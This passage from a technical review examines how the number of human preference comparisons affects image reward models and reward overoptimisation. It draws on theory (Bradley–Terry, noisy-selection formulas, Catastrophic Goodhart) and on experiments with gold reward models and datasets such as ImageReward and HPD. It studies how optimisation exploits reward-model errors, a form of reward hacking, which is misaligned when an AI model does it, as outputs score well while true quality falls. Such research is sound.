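Here $d$ is the number of features, $\phi$ lists an image's features, and $\Sigma$ records how much the images in each comparison differed along each feature. The second factor is small when the comparisons cover the best image's features well. In the example it is close to 1, even though no comparison includes D, because nearly all the comparisons concern sharpness. For an image whose only feature was oversaturation, the factor would be about $\sqrt n$, which would cancel the benefit of a larger dataset.

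The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and true quality is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. The features and their weights must also be bounded, and the comparisons must cover the features of the best output. Reward models that adjust the backbone don't meet the requirement for known, fixed features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues could only prove a bound on the reward's error that includes a term more data doesn't remove. They also note that the pessimistic method may not apply directly to neural networks.

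The failure result is also narrow, since it concerns a specially constructed dataset and a policy that always picks the top-scoring option, as a generator would with no KL penalty. It proves that plain fitting can fail, but does not show how often it does so on ordinary data.

Another theorem in the same paper shows that no method can make the loss shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$ on the hardest problems with a given level of coverage. With a tenth of the comparisons, the smallest loss a method could guarantee on these problems would be about three times as large.

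Pessimism can also fail when its conditions don't hold. The 2024 paper gives an example with three options where people compare one pair 1,000 times and another only once. The single comparison goes the wrong way 27% of the time. When it does, the inferior option gets an infinitely higher score than the best one, because this version puts no limit on the scores. In a small simulation of this kind of problem, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, both plain and pessimistic fitting led to overoptimisation.

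Zhu and colleagues avoided it there by gradually replacing each label with the reward model's own prediction. When a pair is rarely compared, its label moves towards a tie before the scores have changed much. They ran the simulation with only one random seed, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring the benefit.

The KL penalty is a rough substitute for pessimism, which discourages images that the comparisons rarely cover. The penalty discourages images that the original generator rarely makes, which has the same effect only when the compared images came from a similar generator. Pick-a-Pic's images come from older models, so keeping a new generator close to its original version wouldn't necessarily keep it close to the images that people judged.

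### Choosing images by a noisy score

Even when the comparisons cover every feature evenly, the scores contain random error, and training favours images whose errors are positive. Let $X$ be the true quality of a random image from the generator and $Z$ the error in its score, so the reward model's score is $S=X+Z$. Assume $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

To predict quality from the score, look for a number $b$ such that the leftover $X-bS$ is uncorrelated with $S$:

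$$\mathrm{Cov}(X-bS,\,S)=\mathrm{Var}(X)-b\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)\big)=0$$

Because the variables are jointly normal, an uncorrelated leftover is also independent of the score, so it averages zero at every score. The expected quality of an image with score $s$ is therefore

$$\mathbb E[X\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;s$$

If noise and signal have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an image that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, 1 point better than the mean. Suppose both variances are 1 and a program picks the highest-scoring of ten images. The winner's score averages 2.18 points above the mean, and its true quality averages 1.09 above. A perfect judge would pick images averaging 1.54 in quality. Choosing from 100 images raises the program's average score to 3.55 and the average quality to 1.77.

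Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result. The ideal generator weights images by $e^{(X+Z)/\beta}$. Because this weight splits into separate factors for $X$ and $Z$, true quality rises by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/\beta$ and the error by $\mathrm{Var}(Z)/\beta$. With both variances and $\beta$ equal to 1, the score rises by 2 and quality by 1. Quality would also have risen by 1 without the noise, but the noise doubles the KL divergence from the original generator, from 0.5 to 1. At a fixed KL divergence, noise with the same variance as true quality reduces the gain in quality to 71% of what a perfect reward would give.

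To sketch the effect of a smaller dataset, suppose that all of the error comes from limited data, that the error's variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, and that with 10,000 comparisons it equals the variance of true quality.

| Comparisons | Error variance | Share of a high score that is real | Quality gain at a fixed KL divergence, relative to a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
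| 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 91% | 95% |

The starting point of 10,000 is arbitrary, and real reward models also make errors that more data of the same kind won't remove. The pattern is still informative, because quality falls much more when the number of comparisons drops from 10,000 to 1,000 than when it drops from 100,000 to 10,000. Under different assumptions, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a gain that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

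The same normal model also gives a reward model's accuracy from its noise level. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses it to relate that accuracy to the true reward lost in training. When noise and signal are equal, the reward model ranks the truly better of two random images higher 75% of the time. At 65% accuracy, only 21% of a high score would reflect true reward.

Published preference accuracies need adjusting before anyone uses them this way, because the human labels contain errors. If each label is right 78% of the time, as the agreement between Xu and colleagues' annotators suggests, a reward model that matches 65% of labels identifies the truly better image about 77% of the time. About 56% of a high score then reflects real image quality. This assumes that labelling errors are equally common on every pair, but they are probably more common on close pairs, where people disagree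 more.

### How true quality can fall

Noise of this kind makes training less effective and the reward model's scores too high, but it can't make true quality fall. The fraction in the formula is positive however noisy the scores are, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about this formula. Quality can stall or fall as the score rises only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on quality.

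A reward model's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows. For example, a model might occasionally give a random image 50 extra points by mistake. Most images with moderately high scores would still be good, but nearly all extremely high scores would be mistakes. If mistakes are unrelated to quality, the images with those scores would be only average.

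Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting for ever higher scores returns expected quality to its original average if the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail. They also show that a KL penalty may not help, because a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely producing outputs that the reward model greatly overrates, which hardly changes its output distribution. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes expected quality rise without limit.

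Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models for language. They tested one on text written by a language model, and its scores were close to a normal distribution. On random strings of tokens, that model's results were ambiguous, while the other model's scores looked normal. They concluded that heavy tails probably don't explain the falls in quality that other researchers had observed, and that the reward models' errors probably depend on quality.

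Errors that depend on quality can do more damage, because they can lower quality below its starting level. Suppose a generator makes three kinds of image. Ordinary images make up 90% of its output and have quality 0 and score 0. Good images make up 9.9% and have quality 1 and score 1. The remaining 0.1% have a flaw that the reward model rewards, so their quality is −2 but their score is 3. The ideal generator for each value of $\beta$ then performs as follows.

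| KL penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of flawed images | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2.92 | −1.89 |

With a strong penalty, good images increase much more than flawed ones in absolute terms, and quality nearly doubles. As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, but flawed images come to dominate because they score highest.

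In this example, a shortage of comparisons could cause the fall by leaving the flaw out of the data. A dataset of 100 comparisons contains 200 images, and there is an 82% chance that none of them has the flaw. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 20 flawed images on average, and people would mark most of them down. The reward model would still have to learn to recognise the flaw from those few examples. With no examples, its score for flawed images depends entirely on how it extrapolates from other images.

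A reward model extrapolating from a small dataset might underrate an unfamiliar kind of image just as easily as overrate it. Training steers the generator toward overrated kinds, and the generator would rarely make underrated ones. With many unfamiliar kinds of image, some are likely to be overrated.

More comparisons help here only if they include images with the flaw. If the annotators overlook the flaw, for example because they judge small thumbnails, more of their judgements would make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

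### When a reward trains slowly

A reward model can also make training slow, which would make it more expensive. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, link the speed of training to reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the outputs that a model currently produces for the same prompt. For a prompt $c$, it equals half the average squared gap between two random outputs:

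$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(c,x)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r(c,x)-r(c,x'))^2\big]$$

If all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, the policy gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that it also can't grow quickly during training, because its own rate of change is small too. They conclude that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

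This minimum time doubles if the variance is eight times smaller and grows tenfold if it is a thousand times smaller. The result holds for both the reward model's score and true quality. It is a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a generator slowly, because preference accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gave four images scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 could rank them perfectly and still provide almost no gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The inaccurate model does this by scoring a single very good output much higher than all the others.

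Another experiment tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a large reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models used for training was perfectly accurate because it kept the true scores in order, but it squeezed them closer together. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. When training continued for long enough, however, the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

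The theorem covers language models that generate one token at a time. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of outputs. Part of the argument also applies to diffusion models, since any generator's policy gradient is zero if every image gets the same score. The rest of the proof relies on how language models assign probabilities to tokens, but diffusion models draw each step from a Gaussian distribution. The cube-root law therefore may not hold for image generators.

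GRPO avoids this cause of slowness because it rescales the scores within each group, so squeezing them together doesn't shrink the update. The theorem doesn't cover methods such as ReFL and DRaFT, which depend on how the score changes with small changes to an image.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether scarce data raises or lowers reward variance, and earlier results in this section suggest that it could do either. Random error adds to the variance, since $\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, and a model fitted to a few unanimous votes can produce enormous gaps between scores. But scores may stay close together if a team stops training early to avoid overfitting, strongly penalizes large scores, or has no comparisons of the features in which the generator's images differ.

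Razin and colleagues offer some evidence on the type of data, though not the amount. They trained five reward models on the same number of prompts but varied the share of comparisons that used outputs from the language model they were about to train. On a common scale, the variance of the scores was 0.63 when every comparison used such outputs and 0.31 when none did. The true reward had a variance of 0.26, lower than any of the five. Having too few comparisons from the generator being trained could therefore lower the variance and slow training, even when the total number of comparisons stays the same.

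If having few comparisons raises the variance by adding error, training may well be faster, but more of the change in the generator will be towards images that the reward model overrates. A team could check for this before training by splitting its comparisons in half, fitting a reward model to each half, and scoring the same few hundred images with both. Random errors from limited data will mostly differ between the two models, so a high score from only one of them is probably noise. The check can't detect errors that both models make, such as missing a flaw that none of the compared images had.

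## Experiments with simulated judges in language models

To measure how much a shortage of comparisons harms a generator, researchers must vary only the number of comparisons. This would be very expensive with human judges, because people would have to both supply the training labels and judge the results. Estimating one win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgements. Testing ten checkpoints from each of ten training runs would take 250,000, nearly twice as many comparisons as Xu and colleagues collected for ImageReward.

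Researchers who study language models avoid this cost with a gold reward model, a large fixed reward model that stands in for human judges. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and researchers optimise a language model against the smaller one. The gold model then scores the results, and its score counts as true quality by definition, so overoptimisation is easy to see. Labelling takes only computing time, so researchers can train the same network on 1,000 comparisons or 100,000 while keeping everything else fixed.

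### How true quality rises and falls

Later experiments of this kind followed the design that Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI in 2022. Their main language model had 1.2 billion parameters and answered general instructions. The gold model had six billion parameters, and the learned reward models had between three million and three billion. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. A tenth of these pairs served as a test set.

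The experiments optimised against each learned reward model with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, leaving the language model unchanged. The KL divergence from the original output distribution is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for $n=1{,}000$.

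With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score closely followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which means choosing from about 150 responses. The gain falls back to zero at a KL divergence of 16. Halving $\beta$ would move the peak to a KL divergence of 16 and double the peak gain to 2.

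Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Since normally distributed errors can't make quality fall, they attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons, on which the reward model extrapolates badly.

### Fewer than 2,000 comparisons

To study the effect of data, Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation with both PPO and best-of-$n$. They found no simple formula relating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data, although they had found one for reward model size.

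With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Small datasets also allow fewer training updates, so Gao and colleagues checked whether training had simply stopped too early. A reward model that gives both responses in every pair equal odds has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as much computing as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655. The extra passes did not change the gold score, but the extra comparisons raised it substantially.

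So a team with too few comparisons couldn't make up for the shortage here by training the reward model for longer. A larger reward model did help once there were enough comparisons, but larger models did not get past the 2,000-comparison threshold much sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold result contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

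The threshold probably depends on the backbone and how hard the judgements are, so 2,000 is not a safe minimum for images. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a similar effect in full PPO training. A reward model fitted to 20,000 comparisons was less accurate than one fitted to a larger dataset, and overoptimisation began earlier. The two datasets also differed in content, so size may not explain the whole difference.

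### A formula for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues derived the missing formula and tested it. In their theoretical model, there is a large collection of possible responses whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A random share $p$ of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. Someone chooses $M$ pairs without knowing their quality, and a judge compares them. A policy then uses the results to pick a relevant response, but its KL divergence from an original policy that ignores quality can't exceed a budget $K$. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the original satisfies

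$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from the data follows from counting the responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so the policy can't do better than picking the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

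The limit from the KL budget comes from an inequality that holds for every positive $t$:

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Whichever limit is lower applies, however the policy uses the comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get reasonably close to this ceiling. With 2,000 comparisons, a judge could compare every pair among 63 responses (1,953 pairs). If the labels contain no errors, they rank all 63 responses, and the policy can pick the highest-ranked relevant one. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain from this design is at least about 71% of the ceiling. The same holds with noisy Bradley–Terry labels if the policy ranks responses by their share of wins, although it may take many more comparisons.

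If every response is relevant to every prompt ($p=1$) and the KL budget is large, the ceiling is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$. This is about $4.1\sigma$ for 2,000 comparisons and $5.0\sigma$ for 137,000, the size of ImageReward's dataset, so 68 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 23%. With perfect labels, the all-pairs design would gain about $2.3\sigma$ from 2,000 comparisons and just over $3\sigma$ from 137,000.

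Assuming a relevance of $p=1$ is very optimistic, since few answers to one prompt would suit another. With $p=0.01$, the ceilings fall to $2.7\sigma$ and $4.0\sigma$, and the larger dataset's advantage doubles to 46%. A shortage of comparisons therefore lowers the ceiling proportionally more when judgements about one prompt are of little use for others.

In the theory, the qualities of different responses are independent, so the policy learns nothing about responses that nobody has compared. Real reward models do learn about these responses from features that many responses share, so the ceiling is not a strict limit on such models. The formula therefore needed an experimental test.

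### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-$n$ sampling and, separately, reweighting the responses in proportion to the exponential of their scores. Reweighting approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. For every reward model they recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of optimisation, then fitted curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ to these peaks. The table gives the share of variation each curve explained ($R^2$) in some of the settings.

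| Reward model | Labels | Optimisation | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

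In the noisy datasets, 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones. That is higher than the 22% error rate suggested by the agreement between Xu and colleagues' annotators, so the slow growth with $M$ doesn't depend on unrealistically clean labels.

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ much more convincingly than it distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With the smallest reward model and noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Under either curve, each tenfold increase in data adds a similar amount to the peak. Under $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds only about a quarter more than going from 30,000 to 300,000.

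Small datasets do much less harm here than Gao and colleagues' threshold suggests. A single smooth curve fits the whole range, even down to 600 comparisons. Newer and larger backbones may explain the difference, since they already contain much of what a reward model needs to learn.

Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They also made only one pass over the data, in batches of 600, so the model was updated once on the smallest dataset and 500 times on the largest. The curve therefore combines the effects of more comparisons, wider coverage and longer training. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes makes it less likely that longer training explains most of the gain, but it used much older models.

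Reporting only the peaks also favours weak reward models. A team without a gold model can easily miss the peak and lose some of the gain, and it would probably lose more with a reward model fitted to few comparisons.

### How far to let the model move

According to the theory, the KL budget should grow roughly as $\log(pM)$, so a team with few comparisons should keep its model closer to the original. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In the formula with $p=1$, data becomes the limiting factor at a KL divergence of 8.3 nats for 2,000 comparisons and 12.5 for 137,000. With $p=0.01$, the figures are 3.7 and 7.9.

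These figures can't be used as settings for an image generator. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits best-of-$n$ could stop a PPO run far too early. The step-by-step penalty used for diffusion models can also overstate how far the finished images have moved from the original model's.

A team can keep the model close to the original with a stronger KL penalty or by stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two had the same effect, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly found that a penalty slowed the rise in reward for image models, but runs with and without one showed similar faults once they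 reached similar rewards. In Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments, however, the penalty did preserve image quality.

Fresh comparisons can also make it safe to move further from the starting model. If a team splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

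In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version at Google DeepMind. They updated the reward model and the language model as new choices arrived, and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Aouad and colleagues' formula doesn't cover such methods because it assumes that earlier answers aren't used to choose the next pair.

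Too strong a penalty for moving away from the original model can also limit improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges fitted to about 21,800 pairs that a 32-billion-parameter gold model had labelled. They used an online form of DPO, in which the judge compares new pairs of stories from the model in training. When they weakened the penalty by a factor of 50, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100 on an Elo scale, as used in chess. They didn't vary the number of labelled pairs, so the best penalty for a smaller dataset could well be stronger.

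### From simulated text judges to images

Like Razin and colleagues, Raychev and colleagues found that training on a more accurate reward model can produce a worse model. One of their judges agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs, and a later version agreed on 82.3%, but training on the earlier version produced the better story-writing model. Collecting more comparisons may make a reward model more accurate without improving the model trained on it as much.

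A gold model can be a poor substitute for people. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When they showed a different AI judge stories from two pairs of runs, it agreed with the gold model about which run was better in only 42 of 80 cases. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out mistakes by human labellers, such as choosing a response that only appears to be good.

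Best-of-$n$ and reweighting only choose among responses that the original model has already produced, so they can't make training diverge or cause the model to collapse. Aouad and colleagues' results therefore concern errors in the reward, and don't show whether having too few comparisons makes reinforcement learning itself less stable.

No published experiment appears to have trained an image generator against reward models fitted to different numbers of comparisons and measured the results with a gold model. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) varies the number of comparisons, but its method doesn't use a reward model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trains an image generator on one reward and uses PickScore as an independent check. PickScore rose at first, then stalled or fell, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues'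 curves, but the experiment didn't test the effect of dataset size.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, fitted a reward model to existing ratings of photographs, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on it, and used a separate aesthetic predictor as the judge. The predictor gave high scores to nearly identical images whatever the prompt, so they had a vision–language model check for the requested object and set the score to zero if it was missing. Training on the plain learned reward raised that reward quickly, but the judge scored the resulting images lower than those from training on a reward that subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. The reward model was fitted to numerical ratings rather than comparisons, and the study did not vary the amount of data.

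*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods using the same 15,360 ratings from a simulated aesthetic judge. PPO trained directly on the ratings scored 6.13. Fitting a reward model to ratings of the original generator's images, then training on that model, scored 7.22. Collecting the ratings in four rounds scored only 6.24 when training just maximised predicted scores, but 8.17 when it also gave extra weight to images with uncertain scores and limited how far the generator could change. With a fixed number of ratings, training on a learned reward model therefore worked better than reinforcement learning on the ratings themselves.

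## Image reward models trained on more and less data

Researchers who work with real images and human judges rarely vary the amount of data on purpose. Most papers on image reward models collect one new dataset, fit one model to all of it and compare it with older models. The table lists the main datasets. Its figures come from Xu and colleagues and from three later papers that each introduced a new dataset: *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) and *HPSv3++* (2026). HPD stands for Human Preference Dataset. All accuracies are for ImageReward's test set, because results on different test sets aren't comparable.

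| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts | Source of the images | Reward model (backbone) | Accuracy on ImageReward's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1, 2023 | 25,000 | 25,000 | Stable Diffusion | HPS (CLIP) | 61.2% |
| ImageReward, 2023 | 136,892 | 8,878 | Stable Diffusion | ImageReward (BLIP) | 65.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic, 2023 | 584,000 | 38,000 | Four generators | PickScore (CLIP) | 61.6% |
| HPD v2, 2023 | 798,000 | 108,000 | Nine generators, photographs | HPS v2 (CLIP) | 65.7% |
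| MHP, 2024 | 918,000 | — | Generators of several types | MPS (CLIP) | 67.5% |
| HPDv3, 2025 | 1.17 million | Over 160,000 | 16 generators, photographs | HPSv3 (Qwen2-VL) | 66.8% |
| HPDv3++, 2026 | 212,000 | 185,000 | Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ (Qwen3-VL) | 66.0% |

Accuracy on this test set has little to do with the size of the training set. Pick-a-Pic has 23 times as many comparisons as HPD v1, but PickScore is only 0.4 points more accurate than HPS. ImageReward beats both, perhaps partly because the same team of annotators labelled its training and test sets. HPSv3++ had more training data than its row shows, because its training started from HPSv3.

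Another 2023 project, by Lee and colleagues, is harder to compare with these. According to Xu and colleagues, its prompts came from templates that combined colours, numbers, backgrounds and objects, so they were much simpler than what users type.

Some of these datasets also concentrate many comparisons on a few prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the prompts in Pick-a-Pic occurred more than 50 times each and together accounted for 34.9% of the records. In their own dataset, HPD v2, 153,000 of the 798,000 comparisons are test labels on 400 prompts, for which ten annotators ranked every image. The remaining 645,090 are for training.

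### Eight times the data

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of dataset size. They trained the same reward model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 prompts, then measured its accuracy on 6,399 comparisons from 466 other prompts. They also trained a CLIP version on the two larger sets. The second column gives the approximate number of training comparisons, based on about 15.5 per prompt. The first row shows the backbones before training on preferences, when the score is the similarity between image and prompt.

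| Training prompts | Comparisons (approximate) | Accuracy with BLIP | Accuracy with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.76% | 54.82% |
| 1,000 | 15,500 | 63.07% | — |
| 2,000 | 31,000 | 63.18% | — |
| 4,000 | 62,000 | 64.71% | 61.87% |
| 8,000 | 124,000 | 65.14% | 62.98% |

Training on 1,000 prompts raised BLIP's accuracy by 5.31 points. Increasing the number of prompts to 8,000 raised it by another 2.07 points, so the first 1,000 accounted for nearly three quarters of the total improvement.

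The standard error of each accuracy is at least 0.6 points. The difference between 1,000 and 2,000 prompts is only 0.11 points, or about seven of the 6,399 comparisons. The full 2.07 points are probably a real improvement. All the models were tested on the same comparisons, so the differences between them are more precise than the separate accuracies. For example, if two models disagree on 15% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, or somewhat more because many pairs share a prompt. It is unclear from the data whether accuracy was levelling off at 8,000 prompts, especially as Xu and colleagues give only one result for each size, and a different random choice of prompts might have changed it.

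One likely reason for the small gain is that the backbone, BLIP, could already relate words to pictures before training on comparisons began. With 1,000 prompts, BLIP was as accurate as CLIP with 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that BLIP benefits from cleaner training data and from processing the prompt together with the image, whereas CLIP encodes them separately.

The smallest dataset in this test still had about 15,500 comparisons, well above the 2,000 below which Gao and colleagues' language reward models barely beat chance. The result is reassuring for a team that has 15,000 comparisons instead of 120,000, but it doesn't apply to a team with 1,000. Xu and colleagues also reduced the number of prompts and comparisons together, so they didn't test whether many judgements on few prompts would work as well as a few judgements on many.

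Later papers don't include a similar curve, but some of their results suggest the same conclusion. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a newer two-billion-parameter vision–language model to 119,765 of ImageReward's comparisons and reached 66.3% on ImageReward's test set. HPSv3 reached 66.8% with a larger backbone and about 1.5 million training pairs. The half-point difference is within the sampling error. But HPSv3's extra data came from other annotators and newer generators, so it may have been more useful on other images.

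Much of the data may also be redundant. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) cite a study in which a carefully chosen 5% of the preference data gave better results than all of it. They themselves used only 7,459 human comparisons of images from the newer generators FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to train generators without fitting a new reward model.

### How much accuracy human labels allow

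An accuracy of 65% is better than the 50% expected from guessing and close to the rate at which people agree with each other. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on a separate set of 778 pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. ImageReward's choice matched an annotator's 65.3% of the time, about as often as another annotator's did.

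A reward model could match more than 65% of the labels, even though annotators agree with each other only 65% of the time. When two annotators disagree, either could be wrong, but a perfect judge would disagree with an annotator only when the annotator was wrong. If each label is right 78% of the time, as 65% agreement suggests, a perfect judge would match 78% of the labels.

In HPD v2, two annotators agreed with each other on 78.1% of comparisons, but the reward model HPS v2 matched 83.3% of the test labels. Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained on many people's choices can learn their average preference, which is easier to match than one person's. The model was still slightly behind a single annotator, who agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time.

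Label noise also makes the benefit of more data look smaller than it is. After a correction for wrong labels, BLIP picked the truly better image about 74% of the time when trained on 1,000 prompts and 77% when trained on 8,000. Under the simple model of normally distributed errors, the share of a high score that reflects real quality rises from about 46% to 57%. A generator trained with the better reward model would gain about 12% more quality at the same KL divergence. That is a modest improvement for eight times the labelling, but larger than a two-point rise in accuracy suggests.

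The same model also gives a rough estimate of how much of the error came from having too little data. If all of it did, eight times the data would have cut the error variance to an eighth and raised measured accuracy from 63% to about 71%, but accuracy rose only to 65%. Much of the remaining error therefore probably has other causes, such as details that the backbone's features don't capture.

How often annotators agree depends heavily on which images they compare. In HPD v2, they agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Every reward model scores a high accuracy on a test set with many pairs from generators of very different quality.

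Strict filtering has a similar effect. For most of HPDv3, Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgements per pair and trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. They report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, but they measure agreement differently from Wu and colleagues. Filtering reduces label noise, but it also removes close comparisons like those a reward model has to make when it scores several images from one generator.

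### Overfitting and tuning

Even with about 130,500 comparisons, ImageReward overfitted and was sensitive to its training settings. In their grid search, Xu and colleagues got the best results with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 70% of the transformer layers frozen. Freezing layers leaves fewer parameters that can memorise individual choices. The 63% accuracy when trained on 1,000 prompts suggests that an eighth of the data was still enough for a usable model.

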